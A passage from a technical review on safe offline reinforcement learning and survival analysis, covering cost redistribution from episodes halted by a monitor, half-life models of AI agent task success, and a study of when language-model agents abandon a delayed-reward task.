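Another method keeps the CMDP but uses the timing of a failure to change its costs. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. A supervisor or automatic monitor stopped each unsafe episode at its first violation, so the record of that episode contains one stop signal but doesn't identify the earlier actions that led to it.

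Their method, RCI, trains a network to predict from the beginning of an episode whether it will end in a stop. The cost of each step is the change in this prediction. At the last step, a correction makes the costs add up to 1 for a stopped episode and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the predictions in two episodes of four steps are as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
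| Stopped episode, prediction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 | |
| Stopped episode, cost | 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Safe episode, prediction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Safe episode, cost | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the stopped episode, much of the cost moves to step 3, where the danger first became apparent. The total costs stay the same, so Gelo and colleagues can prove that the feasible policies, the best policy and the Lagrangian are also unchanged, even if the network predicts badly. The proof uses undiscounted costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost from step 100 to step 50 would raise its weight from 0.37 to 0.61.

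RCI and SRPL both turn one failure into information about many earlier states. RCI puts that information into the costs, and SRPL puts it into the agent's input. Neither changes which policies are feasible, so a policy that met the cost limit despite a rare disaster still meets it.

RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold on a highway driving task and a robot arm task with a hazard to avoid. On the highway, a cost critic trained on the raw stop signal predicted almost no cost until the moment of the violation, even when the car was already dangerously close to others. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The RCI agent's return was not significantly lower than that of an agent that ignored safety, but there were too few training runs to rule out a moderate loss.

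The recorded episodes came from policies that ignored safety and often collided, so the network had many failures to learn from. Gelo and colleagues point out that the network learns which situations tend to precede a stop, not necessarily which ones cause it. Their method handles only one yes-or-no constraint, and they leave degrees of severity for future work.

### Survival curves for language-model agents

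Researchers have also applied survival analysis to language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used success rates on software and research tasks, with task length measured by how long a human takes. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute of human work. Under this model, success has a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

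Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts 80 percent success on tasks of about 19 minutes, compared with the measured 15, and 99 percent success only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls as a task continues. If so, agents do better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts and worse on short ones, so very high reliability would require even shorter tasks.

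A group's hazard can decline even if no single run becomes safer with time. As Ord explains, this happens when the group mixes tasks with different constant hazards, because the hardest tasks fail early and drop out. For example, if half the tasks have a hazard of 20 percent per step and half have 1 percent, the average hazard starts at 10.5 percent. After ten steps it is about 3 percent, although no task has become easier. SRPL's buffer can produce the same misleading decline when it mixes runs from a dangerous old policy with runs from a safer new one.

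In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) recorded when each run failed. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the episode or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in about 17 percent of 84,540 episodes across eight models. The researchers treated runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored. They estimated the hazard from the step number, the model and the experimental condition, such as whether the agent could see what others did.

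Two runs of the same model in the same condition therefore have the same estimated hazard at step 7, even if one agent has just written that it is tired of waiting. These estimates can help an operator choose between models or decide how often to check on them, but they do not show which run is about to fail. An S2C model is at least an attempt to do this, because its forecast depends on the current state.

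The agents' written reasoning might help predict failure in individual runs. Bogdanov and colleagues found that agents that failed early more often wrote about impulse or craving, while those that failed late more often wrote about fatigue or weighed costs and benefits. However, they analysed only what agents wrote just before giving in. Without the corresponding text from agents that kept waiting, the false-alarm rate is unknown.
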